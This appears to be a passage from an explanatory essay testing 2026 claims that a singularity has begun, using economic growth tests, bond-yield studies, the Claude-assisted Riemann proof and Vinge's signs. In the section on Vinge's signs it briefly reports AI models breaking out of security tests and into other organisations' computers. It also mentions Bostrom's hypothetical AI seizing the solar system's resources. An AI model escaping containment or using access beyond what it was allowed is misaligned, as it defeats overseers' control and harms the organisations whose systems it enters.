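*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It corrects English wages for the effects of plague and population, and finds no productivity growth before 1600. It estimates that productivity then grew by 2 percent a decade until 1800, and by 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860, which is still only about half a percent a year.

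The economic historian Joel Mokyr used an example, later repeated by Wrigley, to show why a revolution can be hard to see in national figures. A modern sector makes up 10 percent of the economy and grows by 4 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent, so the whole economy grows by 1.3 percent. After twenty years the modern sector has more than doubled, but overall growth has risen only to about 1.5 percent. The two sectors become equal in size only after about 75 years, when the whole economy is growing by 2.5 percent a year.

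Output per head also leaves out population growth. Total output grew by 1.32 percent a year between 1780 and 1801, almost twice the rate of 1700 to 1760, because the population was growing quickly. By the early nineteenth century population growth had reached about 1.7 percent a year. Earlier experience suggested that such growth would make people poorer, and Wrigley finds it extraordinary that it didn't.

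### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, leading economists of their age, all expected growth to run out. Smith thought a country could acquire its "full complement of riches" and then advance no further. He believed Holland had nearly done so, and he took interest rates as a sign. The Dutch government could borrow at 2 percent and the British at 3, which suggested that profitable investments were scarcer in Holland and that Britain was following the same path. Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing country must farm poorer and poorer land, so each extra worker adds less output.

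The three economists had good reason to think that land limited growth. Until the Industrial Revolution, it had supplied food, fodder, firewood and most raw materials, and there was only so much of it. Wrigley estimates that plants across what is now the United Kingdom could have captured, at best, the energy of about 40 million tons of coal a year. British mines produced 287 million tons in 1913, about seven times as much. Coal let the country draw on plant growth stored up over millions of years, so the limit no longer applied. Wrigley concludes that the key feature of the Industrial Revolution was less an acceleration than "the absence of any deceleration".

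Adam Smith had a particularly good chance to notice the Industrial Revolution. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, finds no sign that he did, although Watt worked in Glasgow University's instrument workshop from 1756 to 1765 and Smith was a professor there for most of that time. Times Higher Education's *Hands hidden, change unseen* credits Wrigley with showing that none of Smith's contemporaries was meaningfully aware of it either. Smith died in 1790, before most of it had happened. Malthus and Ricardo lived to see more of it but also failed to recognize it, and even in the mid-nineteenth century John Stuart Mill still worried that limited land would eventually hold back manufacturing.

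Their forecasts all erred in the same direction, so they seem to have failed more because of a shared bias than because the future was unpredictable. Someone who had asked what would happen if coal replaced wood and muscle might have made a better forecast.

### Recognising such a change from inside

Bostrom's traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing anything, whereas people in 1800 could see the mills and steam engines but misjudged where they would lead. Early growth figures are therefore poor evidence of whether a change of this size is under way. Britain would have grown slowly at that stage with or without an industrial revolution, so slow growth in 1800 was almost no evidence for or against one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

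A better clue was that the limit on growth had begun to give way. By the early nineteenth century, British coal output had passed 20 million tons a year, seven times that of continental Europe. The Dutch had grown rich a century before the British by similar means, with good farming, open markets and peat for fuel, and then stalled. An observer could not have told from growth alone which country would keep growing. For a future change, the equivalent questions are what economists expect to limit growth, which Hanson says is human labour, and whether that limit is giving way.

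The comparison has limits, and people who claim that a singularity has begun can easily misuse it. In almost every year of history, no acceleration was visible, nearly always because no revolution was happening. Smith also had no national accounts, whereas governments now publish output every quarter. Most importantly, the British change was small enough to be hidden by changes in the harvest. Hanson's later summary on Overcoming Bias, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, notes that each switch between growth modes took less time than one doubling under the old mode, which would now mean less than about 15 years. An economy that had started to double every year, let alone every month, could not go unnoticed for decades.

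The iPhone was too small a change to count as a singularity. The cluster of technologies it belongs to has not yet changed the world as much as coal, steam and factories did, and economic growth did not jump after the iPhone arrived.

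## Economic tests

If human labour now limits economic growth, the statistics should show whether machines have started to lift that limit. The Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) and applied them to the United States. An earlier working paper with the same title (Nordhaus, 2015) gives most of the data in full. By a singularity he means a sharp acceleration of growth driven by computing and AI, and he dates it to when the economy starts to grow by more than 20 percent a year.

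### Two routes to faster growth

Cheaper computing doesn't by itself speed up economic growth. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012, yet American productivity growth slowed slightly after the Second World War. He points out that people who love their iPhones still need food, and most of what people buy still takes labour, energy and materials as well as information.

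Nordhaus's test depends on how easily information can replace other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people use relatively more of something when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1.25, people respond to a 1 percent fall in the relative price of information by buying about 1.25 percent more of it relative to other things, so the share of their spending that goes to information rises. If the elasticity is 0.8, they buy only about 0.8 percent more and the share falls. The dividing line is therefore 1, and Nordhaus applies it both to what consumers buy and to how companies produce.

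On the demand side, consumers shift their spending towards the goods whose productivity grows fastest. If they do, those goods count for more in the average, and total growth rises. The ratio of spending on information to spending on everything else changes each year by

(elasticity − 1) × (productivity growth in information − productivity growth elsewhere)

If the elasticity is 1.25 and productivity grows 10 percent a year in computers and not at all elsewhere, spending on computers grows 0.25 × 10, or 2.5 percent, a year relative to other spending. Computers made up about 2 percent of American consumption in 2000, so their share would reach 2.6 percent after a decade, which Nordhaus says is almost exactly what happened. At that pace they would need more than 150 years to reach half of all spending. Even then, total growth by this route could never exceed growth in the fastest sector, here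 10 percent. For this reason, Nordhaus stopped calling it a singularity in the 2021 article.

The supply-side route has no ceiling. Here companies replace workers with what Nordhaus calls information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets. Output grows at a weighted average of the growth of its inputs:

growth of output = a × (growth of capital + improvement in its quality) + (1 − a) × growth of labour

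The weight a is capital's share of income. If capital and its quality together grow by 12 percent a year and the workforce doesn't grow, output grows by 3.6 percent when a is 30 percent and by 9.6 percent when a is 80 percent. With an elasticity above 1, capital's share keeps rising towards 100 percent as capital improves. The economy also produces capital, unlike labour, so faster growth of output lets capital grow faster. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero, and growth per person eventually stops because labour limits output.

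Nordhaus simulated the favourable case with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passed 20 percent a year around when capital's share of income passed 80 percent, and it exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages soared too, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. An economic singularity of this kind therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

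The model produces a type I explosion because growth stays finite at every date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus's tests do not distinguish type I explosions from type II.

### Nordhaus's results

The table lists the seven tests in the 2015 version, all with American data. Multifactor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't account for.

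| What should happen before a singularity | Data | What happened | Result | When growth would pass 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods that get cheaper | 89 categories of consumption, 1929–2012 | It shifted slightly away from them | Negative | – |
| Productivity growth rises | Multifactor productivity, 1949–2014 | It averaged 1.3% a year and declined slightly | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | National income, 1948–2013 | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
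| Capital goods get cheaper, ever faster, relative to wages | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | Negative | – |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Capital grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative | – |
| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% to 6.4% of the stock | Positive | More than 100 years away |
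| Wages grow faster | Real hourly pay, 1960–2013 | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative | – |

The published article keeps four of the six supply-side tests and replaces the ones on capital prices and wages. One replacement tests whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Nordhaus called the result ambiguous because earlier studies put the elasticity too close to 1 to tell. The other tests whether productivity is rising unusually fast in industries that use computers but don't make them, as it should if the statistics miss improvements in the computers. He found no broad rise. Two of the six tests are still positive, and the dates are unchanged.

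Neither positive result is strong. Capital's share here means all income other than pay, including rent, royalties and small-business owners' income. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors, which would produce a rise whether or not a singularity was approaching. The likelihood ratio is therefore not far above 1.

The projection for information capital depends heavily on the starting year. Intellectual property, computers and other information equipment together rose from 4.6 percent of the capital stock in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012. At that percentage growth rate, their share would reach 80 percent in about 2150. But nearly all of the increase came before 1990, and at the pace since then it would take more than four centuries. The 80 percent mark is a rough guess at where the acceleration would become obvious. In Nordhaus's simulation it refers to capital's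 share of income, but he also applies it to information's share of the capital stock.

### The same series since 2013

Capital's share of income has continued to rise. In late 2025 American workers received about 54 percent of the income of nonfarm businesses, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That leaves about 46 percent for capital in Nordhaus's broad sense. He estimated that capital's share in this sector had risen by about 0.42 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate it would take about 80 years to rise the remaining 34 points to 80 percent, so his projected date has barely changed after a decade of further data.

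Productivity has grown faster than in the years he studied, but not remarkably fast. Output per hour in American business has grown by about 2 percent a year since the end of 2019, close to its average since 1947 and well below the pace of 1995 to 2004. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year, no faster than before the first chatbots.

A larger objection is that the tests extend trends from a period when computers could do only a small part of human work. The elasticity of substitution can change, as the 2021 article concedes, because it depends on what machines can replace at the time. It could rise quickly if AI learned to do most jobs. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, argues in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that AI could differ from steam, electricity and computers by helping to produce new knowledge. *An Approach to Technical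 AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Nordhaus's estimate of a century but also cites a survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who found that AI could raise growth dramatically in a range of economic models.

Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative and intended for others to repeat the tests as new data arrived. The tests are more useful for deciding whether an economic singularity has started than for predicting when one will start.

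### How fast explosive growth would be

Nordhaus's 20 percent is one of several proposed thresholds. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Coefficient Giving report on explosive growth, sets his at world output growth of at least 30 percent a year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, adopt his figure and note that this would be a tenfold increase in the growth rate, about as large as the increase that came with the Industrial Revolution. They call it a rough approximation.

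Christiano's 2018 test is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If it does, he calls the arrival of powerful AI a slow takeoff, and if it doesn't, a fast one.

| Growth of world output | Source | Years to double | Size after ten years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Roughly today's rate | 23 | 1.3 |
| 19% a year | Christiano's four-year doubling | 4 | 5.7 |
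| 20% a year | Nordhaus | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% a year | Davidson | 2.6 | 14 |
| 100% a year | Christiano's one-year doubling | 1 | 1,024 |

Even Christiano's slow takeoff would feel fast. Suppose the growth rate doubled every year, from 3 percent to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and then 192 percent. This counts as slow because output would more than double over the four years ending with the 48 percent year, two years before it first doubled in a single year. A fast takeoff would require growth to jump even more abruptly. If the rate quadrupled each year, from 3 percent to 12, 48 and 192, output would grow by only 76 percent over the four years ending with the 48 percent year, then almost triple in the next year.

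Governments could use economic data as a warning of a slow takeoff, because they would see several years of unprecedented growth before the most extreme changes arrived. In a fast takeoff, the statistics might not be compiled until after those changes. Even the lowest of these thresholds is about six times the current growth rate, so there is little room to argue that the economy has already reached one.

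### What interest rates should show

The price of a thirty-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next thirty years, whereas output figures describe the past. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to find out whether markets expect transformative AI. They define this as AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction.

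Both expectations should push rates up. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. If fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more interest. In the simplest standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth of consumption per person

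Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With a γ of 1, impatience of 1 percent and consumption growth of 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected consumption to grow by 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent.

Chow and colleagues support the link with data from inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher growth over the next ten to twenty years tended to follow higher real rates. They found similar results in 89 countries, using professional forecasts of inflation to calculate real rates. But the observations overlap, since two twenty-year periods that start a year apart share nineteen years. Also, people in these countries were not expecting anything like 30 percent growth.

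In the original essay, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates at horizons of thirty to fifty years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

A third possibility is that investors gave it a modest chance. Suppose they were certain that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year for twenty years and then by 30 percent a year for ten. With γ at 1, the yield on a thirty-year bond would be about 9 percentage points higher than with 2 percent growth throughout. If they gave this scenario only a 10 percent chance, the yield would rise by about a third of a point. A bond's price averages over the possible futures, and money is worth so little in the explosive one that the ordinary futures supply nearly all of the bond's value. In this model, a scenario with probability p can raise the thirty-year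 yield by at most

−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

That comes to 0.35 percentage points at a probability of 10 percent and 2.3 points at 50 percent. The limit is the same for extinction. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of a singularity, but weak evidence that they dismiss it.

A change of a third of a point is also hard to detect because many other things move interest rates. By late 2025 the real yield on thirty-year American government bonds was about one percentage point higher than at the start of 2023. If AI were the only cause, that would correspond to a probability of about 26 percent, but heavy government borrowing could explain the whole rise. Economists even disagree about whether some of these influences raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Stephen Miran, while a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that tariffs and other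 recent fiscal policy were pulling the underlying real rate strongly downwards. In March 2026 Halperin, one of the test's inventors, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't reflected in interest rates, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) challenges the theory by distinguishing two kinds of economic growth. More of the same goods would make each extra dollar less valuable, but new goods might make it more valuable. For example, someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a strong reason to save for it.

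Inequality could also reverse the prediction. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour. Annual growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. Maresca drops the usual assumption that everyone shares in the growth. People who live on wages may expect to become poorer even as the economy booms, so they save more and prefer safe bonds.

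Share prices are also hard to interpret. Faster growth should raise profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and investors who feared extinction would pay less for shares.

### How bond yields moved around AI releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it makes sense to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) does this for American government bonds, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

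Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. They began falling ten to fifteen days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often have early access to a model. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so investors weren't simply revising their inflation forecasts.

To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real release dates with random ones 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, changes this large would arise about 4 percent of the time if releases had no effect (p = 0.039, adjusted for the number of bonds examined). For a period twice as long, the figure was 13 percent. Another test, which shifts the whole series of yields backwards and forwards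 in time, gave 8 and 15 percent for the two periods. Together, these results are moderate evidence of a real effect.

They also divided the releases by how forecasts of artificial general intelligence moved on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that seemed to bring good news about the pace of AI.

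This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. In Andrews and Farboodi's version of the simple model, with γ at 2, the effect of the average release could reflect either a fall of 0.049 percentage points a year in expected consumption growth or a fall of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be odd if better AI models made investors less hopeful about growth, but a model that proved safe might reasonably make them less afraid.

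Yields could also fall while investors expect faster growth. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save most of their income, and their savings would push rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which Howard Kung and James Paron co-wrote, also questions whether falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth. In related work, Kung and his colleagues suggest that good news about AI improves the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer, so investors accept a lower return.

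Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. If investors cared only about how fast AI was improving, both kinds of release should have moved yields in the same direction. The difference is consistent with investors also caring about who will collect the profits.

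The effects can't simply be added up. If 30 releases had each permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, yields would have fallen by 3 percentage points in about three years, but long-term American yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Either the effects wore off or other forces outweighed them. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take transformative AI seriously. Until economists agree on which way rates should move, we can't infer from a change in rates whether investors expect a singularity.

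### Where the economic tests fail

A modest acceleration in economic growth takes years to show up in the figures. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average of n years has a margin of error, at two standard deviations, of about 4 ÷ √n points. A rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent would then take 16 years to stand out, whereas a rise to 20 percent would be unmistakable in the first year. This lag makes a singularity hard to detect in its early stages, but not once it is well under way.

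The tests also miss much of the value of free services. Nordhaus estimated that counting the value of time people spend online for pleasure would add only 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth. But his assumptions (245 million adults, half an hour a day each, worth an extra $9 an hour) give about $400 billion a year, not his $135 billion, so the correction should be about 0.11 points. His correction for unrecorded improvements in the information technology that consumers pay for should be 0.25 points, not 0.025. These errors weaken his claim that free goods and gadgets hardly matter to the productivity slowdown, but even the corrected amounts are too small to hide growth of 20 percent.

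Bottlenecks are a deeper difficulty, because they can hide an enormous technical advance. In a simple example, half of all workers produce information, half cook meals, and people always want the two in the same proportion. If AI does all the information work, everyone can move into cooking, output doubles, and growth then stops. The statistics would show only a temporary rise in growth, even if the AI were a superintelligence. A negative result on Nordhaus's tests is therefore strong evidence against a singularity defined as explosive growth, but much weaker evidence against one defined as superhuman minds.

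Finally, markets can be wrong, and investors have little incentive to correct them here. Someone who is sure that interest rates are too low can bet on a rise, but may have to wait decades to collect. The winnings would also matter less if explosive growth had already made everyone rich, and nobody could collect them after human extinction.

The iPhone passed none of these tests. The productivity slowdown continued after its release, capital's share of income had already been rising since about 2000, and computers made up a smaller part of the American capital stock in 2012 than in 1990.

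## The claims of 2026 that a singularity has begun

In 2026, several people who run AI companies declared that a singularity had begun or was close, although economic growth has stayed ordinary. As far as anyone has reported, none of them defined the word. We can still check their claims against signs that others named beforehand, and against measurements of what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

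### The declarations

Musk made the claim in January, July and November. In the summer he pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics, Live Science reports. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful and said in May that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week.

Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him recalling that people used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself.

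A more specific event prompted Musk's November post. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the company's AI model Claude. The next day, Musk called the proof a feat of superintelligence. On 22 November, he wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista (2026) notes that he did not say which model he meant or give any evidence in the post.

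The declarations are very weak evidence that a singularity has begun. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, points out that Musk has made similar claims since 2017. Someone who announces a singularity year after year will do so whether or not one has begun, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Altman had already written in 2025 that we were past the event horizon. Both men also run companies that gain from excitement about AI, though Musk praised a competitor's work in November.

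Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, gains from the same excitement but has dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up". His dismissal isn't disinterested either, since a chip maker may prefer that politicians not take the idea seriously. Hassabis's version, that we are in the foothills, is the easiest to defend and the hardest to test, because nobody can tell whether current progress is the start of a singularity until they know whether one follows.

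The proof is better evidence than the declarations, if it is correct.

### How far mathematicians have checked the proof

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the prime numbers to the points where a function now called the zeta function equals zero. Some of these points are the negative even numbers. He conjectured that all the others lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays about as close as possible to the standard estimate.

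Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, worked on the problem with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He published a four-page note and some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms of logic. Using one program to check another's output is less circular than it sounds. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in the others. Lean also follows fixed rules, so it doesn't tend to produce plausible mistakes as Claude does.

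Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. If that statement differed slightly from the Riemann hypothesis, the check would succeed but the problem would remain open. People therefore have to compare the two statements and look for hidden assumptions.

Within a day, on 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled, that the statement was the right one, and that the proof used no unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the code on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications, according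 to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that another team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, and also called it correct.

The joint statement covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves a more general version, which concerns a family of similar functions.

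Mathematicians have not yet understood the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that at the start of December no journal had published an account that people could read, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. The lack of a prize is no reason to doubt the proof, because Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so even a correct proof could not have won it yet. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, put his confidence at 98 or 99 percent, which seems about right.

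### How strongly the proof supports Musk's claim

A sign named in advance is stronger evidence than one picked afterwards, because no one can have chosen it to fit what happened. The Riemann hypothesis was named in advance. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove it and converts the solar system into computing hardware to help. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Yudkowsky wrote after Alpöge's announcement that people had named this one result beforehand as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

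The proof also came earlier than most people expected. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year.

Their figure allows a rough calculation. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly have proved the hypothesis by now, and an AI that is very good at mathematics but ordinary elsewhere had a 10 percent chance of doing so. The proof then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone who thought a superintelligence 1 percent likely should raise that to about 9 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent should raise it to just over 50 percent. Both are large changes, but neither makes superintelligence undeniable.

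A ratio of 10 may be too high. A few years ago, proving the Riemann hypothesis seemed to require a mind generally superior to ours. But since September, AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that mathematicians regard as a step towards the full one. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating still calls the November result "several orders of magnitude more shocking". But anyone who had followed the autumn's results could have given a narrow mathematical AI a better chance than the superforecasters did.

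Claude did not work alone, either. Alpöge chose the approach, which starts from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end of the work.

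Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI. It became public hours after Alpöge's announcement, though he had shown other mathematicians his work months earlier. The draft has gaps, and mathematicians are still reading it. If they can fill the gaps, one person will have done without AI what Musk took as proof of superintelligence.

### The signs Vinge named

Vinge, who died in 2024 and so had no stake in the arguments of 2026, described what the approach of a singularity might look like in his 1993 essay, a 2008 article called "Signs of the Singularity", and a 2011 interview. The 2008 article, from the same issue of *IEEE Spectrum* that Newitz wrote about, lists five routes to superhuman intelligence, and progress along any of them is a sign to watch for. The table gives his signs and a judgement on each.

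| Sign | Year | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher levels of work | 1993 | Partly |
| Radical ideas become commonplace sooner and sooner | 1993 | Possibly, but nobody has measured it well |
| Other creative people share the science-fiction writers' trouble in imagining the future | 1993 | No good evidence either way |
| An unexpected event sets off the change | 1993 | There have been surprises, but no runaway growth in intelligence has clearly followed |
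| The change is faster than any earlier technical revolution | 1993 | Not in the economy, and uncertain in AI research |
| Computers become superhumanly intelligent | 2008 | In some fields only |
| People linked to computers become superhumanly intelligent | 2008 | In mathematics, perhaps |
| Improved brains, the internet as a whole, or networks of embedded processors do so | 2008 | No |
| Events happen that no human can explain | 2011 | Partly |
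| You meet people who outperform you at everything | 2011 | No |

The evidence on work is mixed. Vinge expected a smaller and smaller elite to do the productive work. ABC News reports thousands of job cuts that employers attributed to AI, in industries as different as technology and airlines. Marcus replies that employers boast that AI has let them cut staff and then quietly rehire people, which he calls the Klarna effect after the Swedish payments company. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that some executives now want more staff because of AI's costs and limitations. AI can lead to job cuts and renewed hiring at the same time, and job cuts are poor evidence because companies also make them for reasons unrelated to technology.

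Surprise is a weak sign too. Vinge thought the precipitating event might be unexpected "perhaps even to the researchers involved". In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken out of security tests and into other organisations' computers. This surprised many people, but Marcus and the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft blamed careless security rather than superintelligence. Research has always produced surprises, including Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, which did not lead to a singularity.

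The Riemann proof comes closest to an event that nobody can explain. Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Until recently, a mathematician could confirm a long proof only by following its reasoning, so whoever knew it was correct also had some idea why. With Lean, mathematicians can now be sure a theorem is true before anyone understands the argument.

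This had happened before on a smaller scale. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. But they supplied the ideas and left the routine work to the machine, whereas Claude supplied ideas that its human partner has yet to understand. That is a real change, and it fits Vinge's sign. Mathematicians may still come to understand the argument, since they have had the code for only a few weeks and have already made it much shorter. If they still couldn't explain it after ten years of trying, the sign would be much stronger evidence of a singularity.

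Nobody outperforms everyone else at everything. The nearest case is Alpöge, who with Claude's help did something in six weeks that mathematicians had failed to do in 167 years. Vinge thought in 1993 that people working closely with computers might reach superhuman intelligence more easily than computers alone. But Alpöge was already an outstanding mathematician before he used Claude, and there is no sign that it has made him outstanding in unrelated fields.

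### What AI still can't do

Marcus has a more specific test. In a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, he listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do. According to Live Science, they include writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. In July 2026, Marcus judged that existing AI could do no more than two of the ten.

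The Riemann proof might raise his count to three. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but hardly any mathematical result would deserve one more, so the main doubt is how much credit belongs to Alpöge. Marcus's standard is fair for a superintelligence, though it is far above what anyone would ask of a person, since nobody alive has both an Oscar for screenwriting and a Nobel Prize in physics. If a superintelligence had only a 5 percent chance of failing most of the list, while a lesser AI was sure to fail, the failures would have a likelihood ratio of one twentieth, which would more than cancel the ratio of 10 from the proof.

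Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, answered Musk's November post. He wrote that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. He added that robots can't match what an eight-year-old does without any training.

The comparison with the learner driver is a little unfair, because the learner's twenty hours of practice follow seventeen years of watching the world and moving around in it. Companies already run driverless taxis in some cities, though not in all conditions. LeCun's examples also test physical skill, whereas Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by intellectual activities, and someone paralysed from birth could be the most intelligent person alive. The examples are better evidence against a singularity in the economy, where much of the work is physical, and against the slowest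 feedback loop, in which robots build chip factories.

Tests of this kind also go out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures whether an AI can teach itself new skills in unfamiliar puzzles that people solve without much trouble. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored less than 1 percent. By 24 July the top score was 30.2 percent, which Live Science compared with nearly 100 percent for people. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions, and 99.9 percent with added features that OpenAI designed to help it manage what it has already seen. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison. Even on that figure, a sceptic who could have cited the test in March as proof that AI can't learn would have had a much weaker argument by autumn.

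AI still seems to have trouble learning from longer experience. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether AI improves at a complex board game by playing it, and the results suggested that it struggles to. Bostrom told Business Insider that using current AI is like having a brilliant and highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". GPT-6 Astra came out after both assessments, so the weakness may already be smaller than they suggest.

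### Whether uneven ability rules out a singularity

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks AI's abilities are too uneven for a singularity to have begun. He told Live Science that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but weak at common sense and at acting in the real world, and that "the singularity has got to be good at everything and change everything". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney professors quoted in The Week, go further, writing that "no single ladder" exists for people and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

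Seth is right if a singularity means the arrival of superintelligence. Bostrom and Good both required a superintelligence to outperform humans across the board, and no existing system does. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng made a similar comparison in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. She wrote that a helicopter that could reach the top of Everest would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering.

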